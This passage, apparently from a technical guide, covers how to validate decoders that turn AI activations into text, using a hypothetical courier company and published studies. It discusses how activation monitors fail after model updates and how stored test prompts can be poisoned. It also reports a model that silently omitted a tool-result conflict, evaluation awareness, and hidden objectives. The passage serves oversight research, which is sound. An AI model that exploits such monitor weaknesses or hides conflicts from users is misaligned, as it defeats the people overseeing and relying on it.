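Every test so far scores only what the decoder prints. The company also needs to know what the decoder omits, such as an instruction to leave a parcel without a signature, because anyone who relies on its output will assume the message contained no such instruction.

### Why a reading may not mention something

Content can be missing from a reading for different reasons, and each has a different remedy.

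| Reason | Sign that this is the reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The message doesn't contain it | Changing the instruction in the record changes neither the courier's behaviour nor any probe's output | None needed |
| The message contains it, but the decoder doesn't put it into words | Changing the instruction changes what the courier does but not the reading | Ask the decoder about it directly, decode more positions or retrain |
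| A short text can't express it | Even a careful written description affects the courier less than the message does | Allow longer readings, or state the gap |

How far a silent reading should reassure the company depends on how often the decoder catches the content. Let p be the share of messages with the content, s the share of those that the decoder catches and f its false-alarm rate. Then

share of silent readings that hide the content = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

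In the earlier illustration, 1% of messages contained the signature instruction, and the decoder caught 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the decoder doesn't report the instruction in a message, the probability that it is there falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If the decoder caught only 35%, the probability would fall only to 0.7%.

If the reading at a single position doesn't mention something, that is even weaker evidence that it's absent. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) decoded the activation at every token for twelve models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The readings named the word at only 14% to 27% of positions, so someone who decoded one random position would usually miss it. Decoding every position takes a lot of compute, but it may not be necessary. On three of their four datasets,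 decoding a well-chosen 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate, where success means getting a reading about the threat under audit.

Some content never reaches the part of the decoder that writes the text. Wang and colleagues prove that if a decoder first compresses a message with a linear map, it gives the same output for any two messages that differ only in what the map discards. For example, a decoder might average the dispatcher's 16 vectors before reading them. If each vector has 1,024 numbers, the full message has 16,384 but the average has only 1,024. The courier receives the full message, so it can respond to differences that the decoder can't detect.

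A decoder may still produce an answer when the content is missing from its input. When Wang and colleagues gave their decoder only the part of the message that covered the sender's private log entry, it identified the private value 99.9% of the time. Without that part, it was right 2.5% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Blind spots for particular concepts

A decoder can also learn to leave out one concept while still reporting others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows this with 20 copies of Qwen3-8B. Each copy learned to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Half the copies gave hints and half refused to. The researchers trained one activation oracle on the original model and others on the secret-keeping copies, using the same questions each time.

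An oracle trained on the very model under audit might seem the best choice. It was the worst. These are the results for copies that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word task:

| The oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

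The activations clearly contained the word, since the first oracle could find it. The researchers also trained probes on the oracles' own internal states. When the copies gave hints, these probes identified the secret about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, even in oracles that failed to name it. But the same ten copies supplied both the training and test examples, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the copy, which weakens this evidence. The researchers found more convincing evidence when they removed the oracle's extra training from its middle layers and the secret word became more probable again.

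The oracle's blind spot came from its training, not from the model it was reading. When reading a copy with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracles trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The "moon" oracles did the reverse. This may be because the secret was present throughout an oracle's training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to disregard it.

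An average score would hardly reveal that an oracle does much worse on one word than on the others. An oracle that finds each of 19 words 71% of the time and the twentieth word 35% of the time still averages 69%.

The experiment used one model and five artificial secrets, and the gaps were smaller for copies that refused to give hints. It is still a reason for the locker company to measure the miss rate separately for each kind of content. If every message in the vendor's training data told the courier to skip the signature, the decoder might have learned to ignore that instruction. The company could compare the decoder's readings with those of a second decoder trained on an earlier version of the dispatcher.

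### What gets lost in text

Even a perfect decoder is limited by having to write its output as text. A text of K tokens from a vocabulary of V can carry at most K · log₂V bits. *StateBridge* calculates a limit of roughly 1,101 bits for 64 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, however much information the hidden states hold. Many different messages must therefore share the same text, but the limit doesn't show whether the differences between them matter.

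Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, measured the loss more directly. A probe was used to identify the concept one agent was communicating to another. It was right 80.4% of the time when the agents used text and 99.4% when they used a sparse latent channel, which sends a compressed list of features from a sparse autoencoder. Converting a message into text and back replaced 88% of its features with different ones.

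Yet the latent channel never outperformed text on Wenzel's tasks, which involved concepts in several languages. Adding latent features to a text message didn't help either. Wenzel concluded that the lost features mostly or entirely encode surface form, despite having expected agents to have ideas that text can't express.

Other results suggest the same. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that messages between agents that process images and text could be compressed 128-fold with little change in accuracy, though this result comes from a single run. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that agents left most of the available representation space effectively unused.

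So a large loss of features doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of useful content. But these studies measure usefulness by task scores, and an auditor may need information that the task doesn't require. For example, to find out whether the dispatcher copied an instruction from a customer's note, the company would want the exact wording, which is surface form. Wenzel also calls for harder tasks with more complex concepts, where text might do worse.

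### Give the receiver the reading instead of the message

The translation-replacement test measures how much of a message's benefit survives in the reading. The tester removes the latent message, puts the decoder's text in the receiver's prompt and runs the same task:

benefit retained = (score with reading − score with no message) / (score with latent message − score with no message)

The locker company tries this on its ordinary records, with these illustrative results:

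| What the courier receives | Right locker |
|---|---|
| No message | 40% |
| The latent message | 96% |
| The decoder's reading | 70% |
| A correct sentence written from the record | 94% |

The reading retains (70 − 40) / (96 − 40), or 54% of the benefit. The last row helps locate the loss. The courier loses 2 points from using text at all and another 24 from the decoder's errors and omissions. Without that row, a low score could just mean that the courier follows written instructions poorly.

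Andreas and colleagues ran an early test of this type in their driving game, but in the opposite direction, translating people's messages into vectors for an agent. The agent earned an average reward of 1.54 with these translations and 1.35 with random ones, while two agents using their own vectors earned 1.93. By the same formula, with random translations as the baseline, the translations retained about a third of the benefit. Part of the gap may be due to the agent's partner, which was a recording of a human player and couldn't react to the agent.

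A high score doesn't prove that a reading is complete. The most basic reason is that the score covers only what the task requires. The courier can find every parcel without knowing to ask for a signature, so a reading that omits that instruction could retain 100% of the benefit. The company should also record whether the courier asks for a signature, along with any other behaviour it cares about.

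The decoder may also write text that is more accurate than the message it is meant to describe. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) trained a model to reason about school maths problems in eight vectors before answering. The model was right 47.1% of the time when it answered directly from the vectors, but 53.2% of the time when a decoder wrote them out as a solution and the answer was taken from that text. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can hide a slight fault in a vector by turning it into a well-formed solution.

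The locker decoder does something similar when it guesses the locker from the parcel's fragility. These guesses help on ordinary records but not on the matched ones, where the decoder's reading is correct only 55% of the time. If the courier follows the reading on matched records, the benefit retained falls to 27%.

The figure can exceed 100%. In one condition of their registry task, Cheng and colleagues put the sender's registry into the receiver's prompt as text. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 99.9% with the text, 85% with the latent message and 24% with a message about an irrelevant registry. A decoder that copied out the registry would therefore have retained 124% of the benefit, even if it left out everything else in the message. Cheng and colleagues meant this condition as a check on the task, not as a comparison between text and vectors.

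Their results on medical questions show a problem with the denominator. The receiver scored 14.7 points higher with the true message than with a zeroed one, but only 0.4 points higher than with a message about a different patient. A reading that only prompted the receiver to format its answer properly could therefore recover part of the 14.7-point difference. The tester should also give the receiver readings of messages from other examples, and use a task where the right message clearly matters.

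Finally, a receiver can act correctly on a false statement, as the listener in the lever game did when "hexagon" became "few". The test therefore has to be run alongside the checks on individual statements.

### Retest after every change

A company that validates its decoder once will probably update the dispatcher later. Most of the evidence on whether a decoder still works after an update comes from probes, which are simpler than decoders that write text. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models and applied the old probes to the new versions. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

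After fine-tuning, the probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, it fell that much in about 2% of cases. Drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes of personal information and 8% for probes of whether a request calls for refusal. New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared.

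A monitor can stop working even when its AUC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, though AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. An update can shift all the scores upwards, which preserves their order but pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold.

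The usual repair, which maps the new activations back towards the old ones, can leave the false-alarm rate off target. With this repair, Duan restored AUC in all 111 cases that needed it, without using labels. Shire and Kim tried two such maps, and with one of them the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better, so a retest should check the threshold in use as well as the ranking.

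A text decoder can keep working after the model it reads is updated. Torrielli and colleagues trained their verbalisers only on the original models, yet the verbalisers found secret words in fine-tuned copies. On identical text, their output included the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The test used light updates and three secret words, so it doesn't show that decoders usually keep working after fine-tuning.

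A new task can change the messages themselves. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* reports that channels trained for one task gave no detectable benefit when reused on another. In such a case, the decoder may still work but the messages may contain nothing useful to decode.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The sender has further training | Planted facts of every kind, empty messages and the alarm threshold |
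| A different model replaces the sender | Everything, since decoders can fail across model families |
| The decoder reads another layer or other vectors | The miss rate for each kind of content |
| The agents take on a new task | Whether the receiver uses the messages, then new confounds and planted facts |
| The records or customers use another language | The same facts in both languages, with each language's miss rate reported separately |
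| The decoder has further training | Each kind of content against the previous version, especially content that appears throughout the new training data |
| The receiver changes | The message swap and the translation-replacement test |

### Keep planting messages

Scheduled retests can't catch a change nobody noticed, such as a new customer whose orders have an unusual format. To watch for such changes, the company can keep planting messages during normal operation. Each week, software adds 50 invented records with a signature instruction and 50 similar records without one to the dispatcher's queue. It sends the resulting messages to the decoder but not to the courier, so no real delivery depends on them.

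In the first week, the decoder misses 5 of the 50 instructions, or 10%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. After an update to the dispatcher, the decoder misses 15. (These figures are illustrative.) Chance alone would rarely produce so large a rise, so until the company finds the cause, it stops treating a report of no instruction as evidence that there is none. The test also includes records without an instruction, because a decoder could avoid misses by reporting an instruction every time.

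The planted records should vary in wording and stay out of the decoder's training data. They should also look like real records, since a decoder may catch a plainly worded instruction but miss one that the dispatcher only implies. Even then, the miss rate covers only the kinds of content that someone thought to plant, so when an investigation finds an instruction that the readings omitted, the company should add that kind of instruction to the set.

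The stored test messages also need protection. In Shire and Kim's experiments, replacing 1% of the stored harmless prompts with carefully chosen harmful ones left the reset threshold flagging at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The company should check the set's labels before each reset and limit who can edit it.

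## Match the published claim to the evidence

The vendor's brochure describes the decoder as a way to see what agents are thinking, but the company's tests support a narrower claim. On matched records, the decoder named the right locker 55% of the time, compared with 40% when the message came from another example. (These figures, like all those for the company, are illustrative.) Claims about published decoder research have also gone beyond the evidence, sometimes in the paper itself and sometimes in the publicity.

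### A disputed claim about imagined pictures

In 2024 Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima published a method for reconstructing imagined pictures from fMRI scans. They used recordings that Shen, Horikawa and colleagues had released in 2019. Three people had memorised 25 pictures, 10 natural and 15 artificial, and later imagined each one when they saw a word for it.

On an undated web page, *FAQ (English)*, Koide-Majima and colleagues say they reconstructed "arbitrary natural images imagined in the mind". Given a reconstruction and two candidate pictures, a simple algorithm picked the right one 75.3% of the time. With reconstructions from iCNN, the older method Shen and colleagues had used on the same scans, it was right 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing.

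Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reran the released code and raised five concerns.

The published examples may not be typical. The main figures show one participant's reconstructions, while those of the other two, which look worse, are in the supplement. When Shirakawa and colleagues reconstructed pictures that the paper hadn't shown, the results were poorer even for the featured participant. The method also gives a different image on each run, and repeated runs did not consistently match the published images. Someone may have picked the best runs, but the reanalysis doesn't prove it, and Shirakawa and colleagues could not fully control the randomness in the code.

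Shirakawa and colleagues also object that the evaluation was circular. The method adjusts an image until its features match those decoded from the scan, and the evaluation compared images using the same features. To show the effect, they made reconstructions using only the features of CLIP, a model that links images to text. The reconstructions looked little like the targets, but comparing CLIP features still matched them to the right picture about 75% of the time. Comparing them pixel by pixel did so only slightly more often than chance.

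The 75.3% score still supports a claim of recovery, meaning that the scans contain information about which picture the person imagined. The method didn't have the target picture while it was building the image, so a scan with no information about the picture should have led to a score of about 50%. But the score doesn't show that the reconstruction looks like the target picture, which is how most people would understand "reconstructed".

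Even the recovered information may be coarse. Suppose the ten natural images fell into two groups of five, such as animals and objects, and the decoder could detect only the group. It would always beat the five pictures in the other group and would beat the four others in its own group half the time:

(5 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 78%

Zhang and colleagues give the general formula. With many pictures in ten equal groups, a decoder that can identify only the group scores 95%.

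The other three concerns are about whether the method is new. Koide-Majima and colleagues had added CLIP features and a Bayesian sampling step meant to explore the range of images that fit the scan. Shirakawa and colleagues compared versions with and without each addition, using similarity measures that the method had not optimised, and no version was consistently best. The sampling step came after 1,000 steps of ordinary optimisation and hardly changed the images, moving the pixels by an average of 4.89 on a scale from 0 to 255. Finally, sampling is mainly useful for showing how uncertain a reconstruction is, but the method kept only the last sample.

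The FAQ page doesn't mention the reanalysis, and there appears to be no published reply to it. On the page, Koide-Majima and colleagues do defend some of the choices that Shirakawa and colleagues criticise. They scored each method by the features it was built on, which they considered the fairest comparison, but scores on different scales can't show which method's images look more like the targets. They say they left out human ratings because raters vary, and that they had prepared a rating study but none of the five peer reviewers asked for it. Ratings by people who didn't know the right answer would have tested the resemblance directly.

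One objection in the reanalysis is weaker. Shirakawa and colleagues point out that Shen and colleagues had reported over 80% accuracy for imagined pictures in human ratings, far above the 50.3% in the later paper. But both figures can be right, because Zhang and colleagues' summary of the original results shows that the higher one was for artificial shapes. Shen and colleagues gave no score for imagined natural images, which came out badly.

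Both groups have a stake in the dispute because Kamitani, who co-wrote the reanalysis, and Majima, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, both worked on iCNN. The evidence so far supports a claim about ten memorised natural images and three people, but not a claim about arbitrary images.

### Headlines and study designs

Four Japanese research institutions promoted the imagery study in a joint press release, and the news outlets *The Mainichi* and Kyodo News covered it. The table lists their headlines alongside two from the news pages of *Science* and *Nature*, one about a method for reconstructing pictures and the other about the inner-speech study by Kunz and colleagues.

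| Outlet | Headline | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|
| *The Mainichi*, 2023 | "AI-generated imaging using brain activity hits record 75% accuracy" | Choosing between two pictures, where guessing scores 50% |
| Kyodo News, 2023 | "Japan scientists create world's 1st mental images with AI tech" | Scans that Shen and colleagues had already used to reconstruct imagined shapes |
| *Science*, 2023 | "AI re-creates what people see by reading their brain scans" | Photographs that people were looking at during the scan |
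| *Nature*, 2025 | "A mind-reading brain implant that comes with password protection" | Mostly words and sentences that the experimenters told people to imagine saying |

The *Science* headline correctly describes the pictures as ones people saw, but an accurate description of the task doesn't guarantee that the result will hold up. The headline is about Takagi and Nishimoto's method, the StableDiffusionReconstruction decoder discussed earlier. Zhang and colleagues report that in the later benchmark of seen and imagined pictures, human raters matched this decoder's output to the right picture 49.6% of the time for seen pictures and 52.9% for imagined ones. Neither figure differs significantly from chance.

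An accurate headline for the inner-speech study would be "Implant can turn silently rehearsed sentences into text." "Mind-reading" is a poor description because the decoder produced mostly gibberish when people thought freely.

Publicity also tends to leave out the experimental conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, every imagery score comes from averaging repeated trials with cooperative participants who imagined what the experimenters specified. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such reconstructions are unsuitable as evidence of what someone remembers or intends.

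### From a pattern to a thought

Many of these claims rely on what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which means inferring a person's mental state from a pattern of brain activity. Poldrack (2006) analysed it in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* An experiment usually shows that people in a certain mental state tend to have a certain pattern of activity. Reasoning back from the activity to the state requires Bayes' rule, which gives the earlier formula for the share of a decoder's reports that are true, with the mental state replacing the content and the activity replacing the report.

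How strongly brain activity supports a claim about a mental state depends on how common the activity is without that state and how likely the state was beforehand. Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a region closely associated with language. In a database of imaging experiments, it was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. If the prior probability of language was 50%, activity there raises it to 69%. If the prior was 10%, activity raises it only to 20%.

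A measured false-alarm rate strengthens the evidence for a decoder's claim, but it covers only the alternatives in the test. An untested state could still produce the same pattern.

The same problem arises when a reading contains a word such as "deception". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, and the readings of its activations referred to deception. Those readings don't by themselves show that the model had planned to deceive the user.

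Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded instead that the model had noticed the discrepancy, because the references appeared only at the token where it gave its answer. They then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs indicated that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's. This explains where the answer came from but doesn't settle why the model didn't mention the conflict.

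Their measure of whether a model suspects a test involves a similar inference. It counted the reading "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to SWE-bench, as awareness. But a model might recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that anyone is testing it. To apply Bayes' rule, we would need to know how often such readings occur when a model is working on a benchmark-like task and does not believe it is being tested. We can't use the low rate in ordinary conversations for this, because few of them resemble a benchmark.

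### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic subtitled its public account of natural language autoencoders "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper gives several reasons to doubt that description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the verbaliser is a black box, so nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. The verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and it may be unable to put some information into words.

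The readings may sound like thoughts partly because of how the researchers produced the first training examples. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each text. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

The public account also states that, according to the readings, Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems. A reader could easily take this as an estimate of how often Claude believes it is being tested, but the paper calls the flagging rule arbitrary and uses such rates only for comparison.

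A third result comes from an auditing game in which an AI agent investigates the model with the hidden objective described earlier. Anthropic reports that agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. It also reports that when agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder gave no benefit. The result therefore supports using autoencoders when the relevant documents are unavailable or hard to find, although most investigations failed even then.

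Anthropic's public account states the most important limitation, which is that readings can be false. It adds that claims about the model's reasoning may also be false, and that its researchers try to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. But people who see only the title, or a caption saying that a reading "reveals" Claude's suspicions, will miss the warning.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described the role of such tools more cautiously. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that catches only some problems is still useful alongside other safeguards.

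### Use imperfect readings to find hypotheses

A decoder's reading can suggest what to investigate even when it is too unreliable to serve as evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in one case replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The readings referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne".

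Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked five such transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the readings mentioned the new language long before the model switched to it, and they rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model was fixating on the user's supposed native language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

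The search makes this case persuasive because it didn't depend on the decoder and could have found nothing. It also helped that the readings were unprompted, so an investigator's question couldn't have suggested Russian.

Lindsey gives another reason to use such tools despite their flaws. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

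The main objection is that plausible but false leads waste time and can distract investigators from better ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that in the auditing game, the autoencoder was almost a distraction for agents that could search the right documents. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to decode, so decoding every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

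A successful case study also doesn't show how many other leads failed. Teams that use readings this way should record every hypothesis before checking it and publish how many they confirmed. If the locker company follows up 40 suspicious readings and confirms 6, it should report both numbers.

### What to publish with each claim

Zhang and colleagues proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that decode mental images and applied it to ten published studies. None reported every item in a form that readers could fully check. Only one fully reported a baseline that breaks the link between the brain signal and the target, and five did so in part. None reported how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures, though researchers could work this out from existing data.

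The checklist is a proposal, and the results describe what the studies reported, not how good the studies were. Zhang and colleagues disclose that they added six of the ten items while scoring the studies, so the exercise was partly exploratory.

The next table gives a reporting standard for the four levels of claim, with wording based on the locker company's results.

| Claim | Tests required | Figures to publish | Wording the result permits |
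|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Randomly planted facts, a clean split, matched pairs | Score, floor, 95% interval, split unit and number of units | "These messages contain information about the locker" |
| Faithfulness | Other-example messages, a text-only model, empty messages, close false alternatives | Floor, gain and interval for each kind of statement; false-alarm rate; number of outputs sampled and how the tester chose among them | "On matched records, the decoder's gain over the floor was 25% for the locker (interval 15% to 35%)" |
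| Use | Message swaps, a change to one fact at the sender, edited readings with controls | Effect of the right message compared with other-example messages, with its interval; success rates for edits and controls | "When we edited the locker in the message, the courier opened the new one in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 5 for random changes" |
| Completeness | Planted content of each kind, the translation-replacement test, retests after updates | Miss rate and interval for each kind of content, benefit retained, model versions and test date | "The decoder missed 5 of 50 planted signature instructions (interval 3% to 22%)" |

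The interval for the 25% gain assumes that the company measured both the score and the floor on 400 independent messages. It would be wider if the messages were related. The wording on completeness covers only signature instructions, because no finite set of tests can support a claim that a reading omits nothing.

These figures mean little if the tester chose the analysis after seeing the results. Before the test, the company should write down the main score, the split, the layer, the prompt, the number of outputs per message and the rule for choosing among them. It should also set the smallest effect that would matter and the rules for excluding messages, then give a dated copy to someone outside the project. It can run other analyses later, as long as it labels them exploratory.

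The vendor also needs a rule for choosing which examples to publish. It could use a random number generator to pick 20 test messages and publish all 20 readings beside the correct records. At 55% accuracy, about nine of the readings would name the wrong locker or none, which would give customers a realistic idea of the tool. If the vendor also wants to show its best reading, it should say how many it chose from.

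Finally, outsiders should run a blind test. An independent group writes new records, passes them through the dispatcher and keeps the answers. It sends the vendor only the vectors and the courier's questions, in random order, and mixes in empty messages and messages paired with the wrong question. The vendor returns one reading per message before it learns any answers, and the outsiders score the readings by rules fixed in advance. They publish the result whatever it is, because a vendor that could withhold bad results could keep commissioning tests until one went well.
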